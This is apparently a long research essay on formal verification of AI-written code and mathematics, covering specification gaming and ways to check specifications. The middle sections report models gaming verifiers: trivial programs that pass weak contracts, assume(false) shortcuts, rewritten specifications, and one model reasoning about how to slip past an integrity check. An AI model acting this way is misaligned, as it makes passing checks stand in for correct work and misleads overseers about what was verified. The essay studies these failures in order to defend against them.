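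Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating theorems is a bottleneck "at least as severe" as proving them, but their numbers don't quite establish this. The share of theorems proved (0.237) and the similarity rating (0.102) are on different scales, so comparing them can't show which task is harder. A model could also get a low similarity rating for a good set of theorems that differed from the reference. Nobody measured how well a human expert would score, and only about 57% of the theorems in the reference files had complete proofs.

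The judge model's accuracy is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't calibrate it against people. When a different model rated theorem statements, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, but a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The low match scores are still good evidence that models often leave out theorems the reviewers wanted, but they don't reliably measure how often this happens.

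Tests that score specification writing and proving separately mostly suggest that proving is harder. According to *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), one model proved fewer than 5% of the tasks but wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict for 52.3% of them. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 finished specifications, so the models only had to write a program and either prove it correct or prove that it failed on some input, with up to 50 attempts at each proof.

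On VERINA, Opus proved its program correct in 15% of tasks and GPT-5.1 in 19%. On 153 tasks from VeriBench, each model proved one program correct. Opus wrote many more programs that passed every test but that it could neither prove nor disprove correct. These made up 60% of the total on VERINA and 39% on VeriBench. When the specification was supplied, these models had more trouble proving programs correct than writing programs that passed the tests.

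That limit is moving quickly, though. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets 161 problems in which a model must write a specification that matches a hidden one, then a program that provably meets it. At first, the best models fully solved only one of them. Miranda and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Claude Code came close to solving the whole benchmark with feedback from Lean. The study also found mistakes in the benchmark's specifications.

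More computation also helps models prove programs correct, but it may not help them specify what the programs should do. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed about 4,000 tokens for each attempt, while the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem produced six billion tokens in total. A model with more tokens can keep trying until the kernel accepts a proof. It can also write a hundred specifications, but it can't use the kernel to find out which one the user wanted. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, proving was probably a bigger obstacle than specifying on small programs with a clear purpose. Specifying is more likely to be the bigger obstacle for stronger models and for programs whose purpose is unclear.

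### Whether the specification is longer than the program

Livshits argues that a complete formal specification for a "chaotic, real-world application" is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself. If he is right, people can't always count on having a short specification to read carefully while leaving the rest to machines. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues instead that a specification isn't always easy to write but is easier than an optimized program.

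How much shorter a specification is than the code depends on the program. A sorting function has a short specification because its purpose is simple, and the specification can leave out the complicated method that makes up most of the code. In a payroll system, each step is simple arithmetic, but the rules on overtime, sick leave and tax may run to hundreds of separate decisions. If the company cares about all of them, the specification has to include them all, and leaving out the method saves very little.

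*Two-Colour Zig-Zag Numberlink on Rectangles* (2026) is an extreme case of a short specification. It gives a method for deciding whether a solution exists to a puzzle in which the solver joins matching points on a grid with paths. The Lean code runs to about 27,000 lines, but a reader has to trust only a short file that defines puzzles, paths and solutions, which is the division of labour the optimists hope for.

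This comparison somewhat exaggerates how short the specification is, because much of the 27,000 lines is proof. Testing Livshits's claim would require comparing the specification with the program alone. The short file also leaves out running time. The work presents its method as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size, but the Lean proof doesn't cover this because Lean has no convenient standard way to count a program's steps. In addition, 154 of the supporting theorems rely on Lean's compiler to carry out large calculations, so the compiler is also part of the trusted base.

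Lean-zip's main theorem is short for a similar reason. It fits on four lines, but it would be longer if it also covered the file format, the archive parser, memory use and how much the data shrinks. Livshits's claim is therefore most plausible for a *complete* specification of a program with many separate rules. Most of the short specifications that people cite against him are partial, or describe programs with an unusually simple purpose.

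A partial specification can still be useful. A payroll company could prove that no employee is paid twice for the same hours without formalizing the tax code, and a reader could check that statement in a minute. But even a short specification can be hard to get right. The "common elements" contract has only two conditions, and the experts who reviewed it didn't notice that it allowed the function to return nothing.

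## What changes when an AI is rewarded for meeting the specification

The experts who approved the "common elements" contract made an honest mistake, which might never have mattered if a person had written the program. A programmer who wants the common elements of two lists will write a function that finds them, so the program is right even though the weak contract proves less than people think. The mistake matters much more when a machine tries thousands of programs and keeps the ones that pass, because a function that always returns the empty list meets the contract and is one of the easiest to write and to prove.

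*Specification gaming* means meeting a specification as written while defeating its purpose. The term applies whether or not the system understands that purpose. Training can produce this behavior even if nobody intends it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer rates the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to write a verified program, the verifier can supply the score, such as 1 for a program it accepts and 0 for any other. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

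`advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation`

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the common elements function. Three look for the common elements but contain a small error in the proof, so they score 0. The fourth returns the empty list and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives the empty list an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. Training therefore pushes the model towards the empty list and away from three programs that were nearly right. This can happen without the model detecting that the contract is weak, because it only has to produce the shortcut once, and the easiest shortcuts are the ones it's most likely to produce.

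For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model on Dafny tasks derived from a collection of programming problems. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five validation tasks logged during the run.

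One task, Cowbell Packing, had a contract that guaranteed only that the result would not be negative:

`ensures result >= 0`

In one task, the model's program returned 0, and the verifier accepted it. In another, the contract required the result to equal the output of a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm. The helper's formula was in the file, so the model called the helper and returned its answer. Tan calls both cases "specification hacking", but only the first program is wrong, since the second returns the right area. The second task's specification already contained the solution, so the model could earn the reward without learning to write the program.

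Five tasks can't show how much of the rise came from shortcuts, but Tan's later training run on filtered tasks gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and only 1,149 passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from the original collection, 196 passed. When Tan repeated the training on the tasks that passed, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so some of the drop reflects difficulty. Even so, off-the-shelf models had solved 82% of the benchmark's Dafny tasks, and part of that success probably came from specifications that were trivial or contained the answer.

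### Why hard problems attract flawed successes

Adamczewski's worry that misformalized conjectures are easier to resolve than faithful ones applies even without any training. How much it matters depends on how hard the faithful statements are. Suppose people write 1,000 formal statements, 5% of them have flaws that make them easy, and a prover succeeds on 90% of the flawed ones. The table compares a collection in which the faithful statements are hard with one in which they are easy.

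| | Prover succeeds on 3% of faithful statements | Prover succeeds on 90% of faithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of the 950 faithful statements | 28.5 | 855 |
| Proofs of the 50 flawed statements | 45 | 45 |
| Share of accepted proofs that concern faithful statements | 39% | 95% |

The two columns have the same number of flaws and the same quality of checking, and differ only in the difficulty of the faithful statements. For 95% of the accepted proofs in the hard collection to concern faithful statements, the flaw rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%, or roughly one statement in 570.

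The prover in this example tries to prove every statement and doesn't cheat, but flawed statements come to dominate the problems it solves because they are easier. An error rate that hardly matters in a set of textbook exercises can ruin a set of open problems. When a machine unexpectedly solves a hard problem, people should reread the statement before treating the problem as solved.

Training on such a collection makes the problem worse. In the hard column, 61% of the accepted proofs are of flawed statements, so a prover that learns from its successes would learn mostly from those proofs. It could learn to look first for a missing condition or an impossible hypothesis, although the training might do little harm if the proofs used ordinary reasoning.

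### What mathematicians found in Aletheia's answers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website still listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and no proof assistant checked them. Its built-in verifier, which also works in ordinary language, marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

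Mathematicians then graded these answers. They marked 12 as ambiguous and reached a definite verdict on the other 200:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct.
- 13 of those 63 also answered the question that Erdős had intended.

Only 21% of the technically correct answers solved the intended problem, an even smaller share than the 39% in the illustration.

Most of the 50 misdirected answers came from ambiguous terms. Aletheia didn't have the website's list of conventions, so it confused, for example, two operations that are both called convolution. Other problems had lost a condition when somebody copied them, or were already faulty in Erdős's own papers. The website had copied Problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper, and Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's wording didn't express the problem he had in mind.

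A proof assistant would have caught many of the 137 flawed proofs. Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the limits of formal verification when they write that it "cannot help" with misread statements. If a person had first written each problem in Lean, Aletheia could not have used its own meaning of "convolution". The person might have chosen the wrong meaning, though, and a faithful translation of Problem 75 would have preserved Erdős's mistake.

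Finding the misdirected answers was slow. The longest step was the last, in which experts checked whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether anyone had already published it. That step reduced the count substantially, to 13, and nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature.

### Specifications written in advance

A model's opportunities to game a specification depend on who writes it. If a person writes it before the model starts, the model can't choose an easy one, but it may still return an altered version.

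In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete Dafny programs with human-written specifications and told them not to change those specifications. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed an integrity check, depending on model size, which the researchers attribute to models rewriting the specification. Much of this may have been accidental, because a model that writes out a whole program can easily drop a clause. But a missing clause often makes the proof easier, so rewarding a model only for passing the verifier could reinforce these omissions.

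The researchers therefore gave their integrity check priority over the verifier. One part of it extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. The other looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The score depends on both:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
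| Partial proof, original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A claim assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

Partial proofs earn credit because a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt fails. But a model can also exploit partial credit. The verifier breaks a program's correctness into many small claims, and the score counts how many the model has proved. A model that could add claims would gain by adding trivial ones, so Ma and colleagues fix the list before the model starts. They also give the postcondition the most weight when the model has to write the program. With equal weights, a program with nothing proved about its output scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved in a simple case.

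By the end of training, the largest model's submissions almost never failed the integrity check. Its success rate on unseen programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% under a pass-or-fail reward. Comparing specifications is reliable because the right answer is known, but searching for forbidden commands is weaker because it only finds commands on a list.

Neither check can detect that the original specification was too weak. In another of the paper's experiments, each task came from a bug report in a real Python project and included a formal specification of the behaviour that a fix should produce. The model had to write a small verified program that met the specification and also repair the project itself. In the final evaluation, 87.2% of the verified programs passed, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. A reward for proofs alone would therefore have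 counted some failed repairs as successes. The gap in pass rates doesn't show that the specifications were wrong, because the proofs covered only the small programs, not the repairs.

### Specifications the model writes for itself

A model that writes both the specification and the program can make its own task easier. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) encountered this problem with *AlphaVerus*, a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus. A language model writes the new specification, program and proof together. The researchers add accepted translations to a pool of examples used to prompt the model in later rounds, rather than retraining it.

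The system normally filters out bad translations. When the researchers switched the filters off, the model seemed to translate a large share of the programs, but mainly because it had begun to write `assume(false)`. This command, which human programmers use while debugging, tells the verifier to take a false statement as given, and anything can be proved from a false statement. At first it appeared in a single program, but that program became an example for the next round, and soon the model was using the command everywhere.

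Banning the command didn't solve the problem. The model went on to write trivial specifications, leave small gaps in others, and use a rare setting that permits infinite loops. A program that never finishes can satisfy any condition on its output, because it never returns a wrong answer.

Aggarwal and colleagues use three filters against this. The first searches the text for known tricks such as `assume(false)`. In the second, a language model compares the translation with the original Dafny program and rejects the translation if the two differ in purpose or structure. In the third, a model tries to satisfy the specification with very simple programs, such as one that returns an empty array, and the system discards the specification if the verifier accepts any of them. This last filter would probably have caught the "common elements" contract. It's less likely to catch a specification that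 fails only in an unusual case, because the program that exploits the gap may not be simple.

Bad specifications can remain in published datasets. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in the Dafny2Verus dataset had preconditions and postconditions that were true of any program. Its researchers had a language model judge each task five times and kept 67 tasks by majority vote. The tasks probably came from an AlphaVerus collection with almost the same name. If so, many trivial specifications had passed all three of AlphaVerus's filters.

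Thakur and colleagues use a different defence in CLEVER, where the model has to prove its specification equivalent to a hidden, human-written one, so a trivial specification gains nothing. They also wrote the hidden specifications in a form that Lean can't run directly, because a runnable one may give away the program, as the farm formula did.

This defence is only as good as the hidden specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Some errors let nonsensical specifications pass, because if no program can meet the hidden specification, any other impossible specification is equivalent to it. In 13 other tasks, the description had more than one sensible reading, and a model got no credit if its specification followed a different reading from the benchmark author's.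 Training on such a benchmark would reward a model for reproducing the author's mistakes.

### Specifications written by a second model

Developers can also have one model write the specifications and another write the programs or proofs, as with AlphaProof's machine-translated training problems. If the translator isn't rewarded for the prover's success, its training doesn't push it towards statements that are easy to prove. Its errors are then ordinary mistakes, like a human translator's, although the prover's training can still favour mistranslated statements.

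If developers keep only the translations that lead to successful proofs, they reward the translator for writing statements that are easy to prove. AlphaVerus shows how quickly this can happen, even without changes to the model. Two models may also misread an ambiguous request, such as Lahiri's "remove duplicates", in the same way, in which case the second won't catch the first's mistake.

None of these studies measures how much a separate specification writer helps. The argument for having one is mainly about incentives, and it holds only if the writer's reward doesn't depend on whether the proof succeeds.

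### A specification or a human rater

As a source of reward, a verifier is more consistent than a human rater, and it can't be flattered or get tired. When five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's proofs, four accepted it and one rejected it because a key step seemed too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues used a different version of the proof in their paper.

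People can also inspect a specification before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding large numbers of odd inputs to the program that assigns the reward, to find its faults before a model does. For example, a program that accepts printed output as evidence of correctness may reward code that doesn't implement the function. Nobody can test a human rater this thoroughly, and a rater's standards may change from one day to the next.

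Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Every correct program passes a set of tests, but some wrong ones do too, so a model trained to pass tests may learn to write the wrong ones.

A weak specification also accepts wrong programs, so the same argument applies to it. But people can sometimes repair a specification so that it rules out every wrong program, as with the "common elements" contract. No finite set of tests can do that when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

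But until somebody makes the repair, the verifier rewards the same mistake every time. Human raters make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, and a rater who saw a cowbell-packing program return 0 for every input would probably complain. In Tan's experiment, the reward kept rising and the score showed no sign of the problem, which Tan found by reading the programs.

This is a reason to use specifications for the reward and have people read a sample of the answers that earn it. The sample should be weighted towards answers that are surprisingly short or solve surprisingly hard problems, because those are the most likely to rely on a fault. Even a small sample can reveal a widespread shortcut, as Tan's five tasks did, but it could easily miss a rare one.

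### How much of this is deliberate

There is good evidence that training and selection favour weak specifications, but much less that models in verified settings understand what people want and knowingly do something else. Tan's model produced short programs that passed, as the reward encouraged, and its answers don't show whether it had any idea of the intended task. AlphaVerus copied tricks from its own earlier output.

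The clearest sign of intent comes from one episode that Ma and colleagues logged. The model worked out that no program could meet the task's specification, then added an assumption that made the verifier accept its program anyway. The integrity check caught the assumption. On its next turn, the model reasoned openly about whether different wording would get past the check. That looks deliberate, but the model had no honest way to complete the task, so the episode is weak evidence of how models behave when the specification can be met.

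Some observations point the other way. Sosso and colleagues let Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 report that a task was faulty, and all three did. In its first run, Claude blamed the hidden specification in 66 of the 161 tasks. But these models weren't being trained on the results, so they lost nothing by reporting a fault. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* checks AI-written Lean code by hand for custom code that changes how Lean reads a file, and had not seen a model try this. The post predicts that such attempts will become more common as models improve.

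The training experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems. A stronger model should be better at finding gaps in a specification and at recognising them as gaps. Its written reasoning may not reveal whether it knows it is exploiting one. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about shortcuts teaches it to hide that reasoning, so their check examines only the submitted program.

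## Methods for checking a specification

Training a model on a weak specification can reward wrong programs, so it helps to look for weaknesses before training. People can only compare a specification with a stand-in for the intent, such as a few right answers or a second translation of the same sentence. How useful the comparison is depends partly on where the stand-in came from. If the model that misread a request also wrote the examples, they will probably contain the same mistake.

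### Examples and altered outputs

Lahiri describes two measures that need only a set of tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output. People can use the measures before the program exists.

The first measure is whether the specification accepts the correct output in every test. If it rejects one, it is too strict. The second is the share of wrong outputs, made by altering the correct ones, that the specification rejects. A low share means it is too weak. Lahiri calls these measures soundness and completeness (this soundness is unrelated to faults in proof checkers).

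For example, the "common elements" function might have two tests. Given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it should return [2, 3], and the altered outputs might be [2], [], [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3]. Given [1, 2] and [3, 4], it should return the empty list, [], and the altered outputs might be [1] and [4].

| Contract | Right outputs accepted | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's original | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
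| The original plus "the result is not empty" | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Corrected with "if and only if" | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

The middle row is a repair someone might be tempted to make after noticing that the original specification accepts the empty list. It scores better on altered outputs, but only the first measure shows that it rejects the right answer whenever the lists have nothing in common.

The perfect score in the last row holds only for these tests. If someone added 3, 2 as another altered output for the first test, the corrected contract would accept it, because it doesn't specify order. That is a fault only if the user cares about order. So a person still has to decide which outputs are right and which altered ones are wrong. Lahiri adds that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and models make, since a contract can score well by rejecting only absurd ones.

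These measures exposed the gap in the "common elements" contract that experts had missed. An automatic procedure for altering outputs can produce an empty result without anyone thinking to try one.

The calculation is easy when a specification is a simple condition that a computer can run. Many specifications contain phrases such as "for every x", which a computer can't test one value at a time, so Lahiri's method evaluates them symbolically. The method still has difficulty with recursive definitions on complicated inputs.

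### Questions to the user

Few users will write out dozens of correct answers, so TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, is designed to ask them only a few questions. A language model writes several candidate programs from the user's request, along with some tests. TiCoder runs the candidates and picks tests on which their outputs differ. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each proposed output, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the approved tests.

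In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder first proposes that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user agrees. It then proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and the user rejects this. The user wants each shared element only once, so TiCoder can drop the programs that keep repeats. The user didn't have to read a formula or notice that the request was ambiguous.

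TiCoder's developers tested it with 15 professional programmers. The programmers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. They also reported less mental effort when using TiCoder, and most preferred working with it.

The effect is large enough that it's probably real, but we can't tell from 15 people working on benchmark problems how big it would be elsewhere. The problems were small and self-contained, so a programmer could work out the right output for any input, whereas someone specifying a payroll system may have to ask the legal department what the right output is. The study also measured how well people judged programs, and a few approved examples can improve those judgments without amounting to a full specification.

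TiCoder can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share. For example, a user might ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers, and all ten candidates might keep one copy of each number. Their outputs match on every input, so TiCoder has no basis for a question, and a user who wanted every repeated number removed entirely gets the wrong program. Candidates from a single model are especially likely to share mistakes. Candidates from several models might differ more, but sampling takes much more compute as programs grow.

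Another approach is to show the user the specification itself, in a form close to English. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Its system, Astrogator, expresses the specification as a query in a restricted formal language. The user confirms that the query matches what they meant, and a verifier then checks the model's program against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved correct programs correct in 83% of cases and caught incorrect ones in 92%.

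Those percentages measure the verifier and don't show how often a user would notice a wrong query. The experts' approval of the "common elements" contract is a reason for caution. Councilman and colleagues expect even a good query to leave out part of the user's intent. Someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" hasn't said who should own the file or who may change it, so the query can accept programs that the user would reject.

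### Sanity theorems

A sanity theorem is an easy fact that ought to follow if a definition is right. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to supply some with every new definition. The collection has 2,144 of these test statements, and 98% of them have proofs. These and 608 general facts about new definitions make up more than a third of the collection's statements.

One error that contributors corrected shows how such a test works. In mathematics, a group is a collection whose members can be combined, like whole numbers under addition. A group has polynomial growth if the number of members you can reach in n steps, using a finite set of building blocks, never exceeds C × nᵈ for some fixed C and d. The whole numbers have polynomial growth because n steps of adding or subtracting 1 can reach only 2n + 1 numbers.

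The first Lean definition applied this limit from n = 0 upwards. One number is already reached in zero steps, but C × 0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the limit is a constant, which 2n + 1 eventually exceeds. The definition therefore excluded the whole numbers, one of the simplest examples. Trying to prove that they qualify would have exposed the problem immediately. The corrected definition applies the limit only when n is greater than 0.

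Tests like this are good at catching faults in edge cases, such as zero or the empty set. They catch only what somebody thought to test, so a person still has to decide which facts a definition must satisfy. If one model writes both the definition and its tests, the same misunderstanding can easily end up in both. The tests are also formal statements, so whoever writes them could mistranslate the intended facts.

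Testing a specification thoroughly takes a lot of code. Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at Princeton, built a formal model of network architecture in which 62% of the code exists only to validate the rest. She presented it in September 2025 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, describes the seminar.

### When a proof comes too easily

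*Formal Conjectures* also uses automated provers to check its statements. AlphaProof runs on new submissions before they enter the collection, and provers regularly try both to prove and to disprove the statements already in it. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

Erdős Problem 918 is an example. It asks for an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours, although every part of a certain smaller infinite size needs only countably many. In a 1968 paper, each part should need *at most* a countable infinity of colours. A 1969 paper leaves out "at most", so each part seems to need exactly that many. No graph could meet the 1969 wording if a part may leave out lines as well as points, because a part with no lines needs only one colour. Commenters on the Erdős problems website noticed this, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution even when each part must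 keep all the lines between its points.

If a prover finds a very short proof for a problem that has been open for decades, either the specialists who presumably looked for easy solutions all missed it, or the formal statement isn't the problem they were working on. For famous problems, the second explanation has usually been more likely, because flawed statements make up a larger share of the hard problems a prover solves than of those it attempts.

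A surprising proof of an open problem can warn that the formal statement may not match the original, but this warning is getting weaker as provers improve. *Formal Conjectures* froze a random set of 100 open statements for its first release, and 17 of them now count as solved, 13 with a formal proof. Three others turned out to have already been settled in the literature. A person therefore has to decide whether a surprising proof concerns the original problem.

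Proof attempts also miss many unfaithful statements. The audited sample of 100 contained 14. Four of these had no proof as written and at most two had a trivial shortcut, so proof attempts could have pointed to about six at best.

Their main advantage is that a prover works from the formal statement, not the English, so it can't repeat the translator's misreading. The AlphaVerus filter that tries to satisfy a specification with very simple programs has the same advantage.

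### Translation back into English

In back-translation, one model translates the formal statement into plain English without seeing the original text. A second model then compares the translation with the original. If the formal statement has lost a condition, the translation should lack it too, and more people can spot the omission in English.

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit three machine-made formalizations, including their own of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The comparing model had to decide whether the back-translation implied the textbook's statement, and vice versa. If both implications held, the two were equivalent. If only the first implication held, the formal version was stronger than the original, which is usually harmless. If the first failed, the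 formal version didn't capture the original.

They also had a model compare the Lean statements directly with the textbook. It judged that 42% of the statements from their own project diverged from the textbook, compared with 25% and 18% of those from the other two. One textbook theorem was about square matrices of any size, but the agents had proved seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7, all of which Lean accepted.

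The direct and back-translated verdicts agreed on 73% to 78% of statements, depending on the project. On the project with 78% agreement, each method approved about four statements in five, so the two would have agreed about 70% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Meek and colleagues used a different model family for the final comparison to avoid shared blind spots. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro both made the direct judgments and wrote the back-translations, so one misreading of the Lean could affect both verdicts.

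The models received each formal statement without the definitions it relies on. A back-translator given Mathlib's `Partition` in the group problem would probably have written "partition", which would have hidden the error. The method also assumes the original English is correct. Someone still has to decide whether the source expresses what its author meant, and which verdict to believe when two disagree.

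### Proofs that two versions are equivalent

If two translators work separately and Lean can prove each version from the other, its kernel has checked that the versions are equivalent, so nobody has to rely on a model to compare them.

Two formal statements can imply each other without meaning the same thing. In ordinary logic, any two true statements imply each other, because you can prove each without using the other. By that standard, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. BEq, a procedure for comparing formal statements, therefore requires the proof in each direction to use the statement it starts from.

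*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of BEq on translations of university-level mathematics. The study paired 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 others of the same statements. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent. It found no proof within its limits for the other 70, which leaves open whether they differ. It succeeded on all 46 pairs with essentially the same formal text, but on just under half (67 of 137) of the pairs that were written differently, where a reader would most need help.

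If two versions are equivalent, the second is as faithful as the first. Here an expert had confirmed the first version, so a proof of equivalence was valuable. Without that confirmation, two versions might be equivalent because both contain the same mistake, which is more likely when one model wrote both.

In software, researchers can compare a specification with a program instead. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) tests whether a specification fully determines what the code does. It applied this test to 50 expert-written Dafny programs. An earlier review had faulted 10% of the specifications, and the new test found nine more examples with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code. In one, the specification didn't require an array to keep its length. In earlier benchmarks, the share of examples that passed ranged from 43% to 76%.

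Some of the failures may be harmless, since a specification can leave a choice open on purpose. A more serious problem is that a program and a specification based on the same misreading would match.

### Model judges

The cheapest method is to have a language model judge whether the formal version matches the English. Several groups have measured how often such judges agree with people. *APE-Bench* (2025) took a majority vote of three model judges, but they judged edits to a Lean library rather than translations. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. They also ran LeanScorer, a two-stage scoring method based on a single model.

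| Source | Judge | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APE-Bench* | Majority of three model judges | Edits to a Lean library | 90.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two models that must both accept | 59 translated statements | 91.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LeanScorer | The same 59 | 76.3% |
| Meek and colleagues | One model | 20 translated statements | 90% |

These figures don't carry over well from one setting to another. LeanScorer did much better in *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), where it used a newer model. Its agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the same model with a plain prompt.

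Around 90% may be close to the best possible, because people disagree too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each pair of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the 59 cases. When two reviewers agreed, the model judges matched them about as often as the third reviewer did. The judges' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. People confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances and 10 of 13 rejections.

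A statement about matrices shows how both a model and a person can miss a fault. In English, the statement is that if a non-empty set of matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave the false Lean version 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A prover that tried to disprove the statement would probably have found this counterexample quickly, which is a good reason to combine methods.

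Adding a second judge excluded few more translations. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 that GPT-5.2 accepted across all systems. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that different models make correlated errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

Judges also become less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of both faithful and unfaithful translations. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects nine of those and 99 faithful ones, and the share falls to 8%.

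GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. A review by stronger models classified only four of those as translation errors, though Opus took part in that review and so partly judged its own work. GPT-5.2 also scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

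A model that judges its own translations might also be too lenient with them. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) found no sign of this in one case, where gpt-oss-120b was both a judge and one of the translators. It accepted 22.7% of all candidates, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 30.0% of the same ones. Under GPT-5.6 Sol, gpt-oss-120b's own score was 8.4 percentage points higher and the other translators' scores were 3.5 to 9.2 points higher, so gpt-oss-120b had been the stricter judge of every translator, including itself. However, a model that misreads a sentence while translating it may still misread it in the same way while judging.

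For now, model judges seem most useful for deciding what people should look at first. Someone has to set the acceptance threshold and decide what happens to the statements that fail it. Lee and colleagues, who used a model judge on their algebra exercises, still leave the final decision to human reviewers.

### Less for people to read

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that shortens the reading by finding which parts of a Lean project can affect what a theorem means. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows every definition the statement mentions, then every definition those rely on. It ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, because the kernel has checked the proof.

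This cut the list from 227 items to 14 for a theorem about Brownian motion, and from 1,963 to five for Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series. In a cryptography project, the average cut was only 27%, because the project consists mostly of definitions, which people still have to read. Yanahama and Sannai assume Mathlib's definitions are correct, and they counted items rather than measuring reading time.

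No language model chooses the items, so the list doesn't repeat a model's misreading. The person who reads it can still overlook a fault in any item, and the way a specification is written affects how likely that is. Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested 181 people on 59 logical formulas and found that removing negations and using fewer operators helped comprehension most. Maoz presented the results at Dagstuhl, where Alcino Cunha reported that showing students a counterexample to their wrong specification didn't improve what they retained. Only pointing to the exact location of the error helped them, and only with the task at hand.

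### What the Dagstuhl seminar left unsolved

The Dagstuhl participants disagreed on what a specification is. Some meant a description of how a program should behave, while others would count almost any software artifact, including the code. According to Chechik and colleagues, the field also lacks shared definitions of what makes a specification good. Methods for validating specifications exist, but universities rarely teach them, and many of the methods work in only one domain.

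Several of the open problems concern language models. Participants worried about bias when one model writes both the code and the specification, and wanted different models to check each other. They didn't know how to ensure that the models really differ, or how a user should choose among the candidates.

They also disagreed about using language models as judges. One working group "strongly rejected" using them for verification and saw them as "collaborators rather than judges". Another listed model judges among the promising approaches for tasks with no conventional test. Later measurements by Zhang and colleagues partly support both views. The judges were about as accurate as an extra human reviewer, but their rejections meant little once the translators had surpassed the judges.

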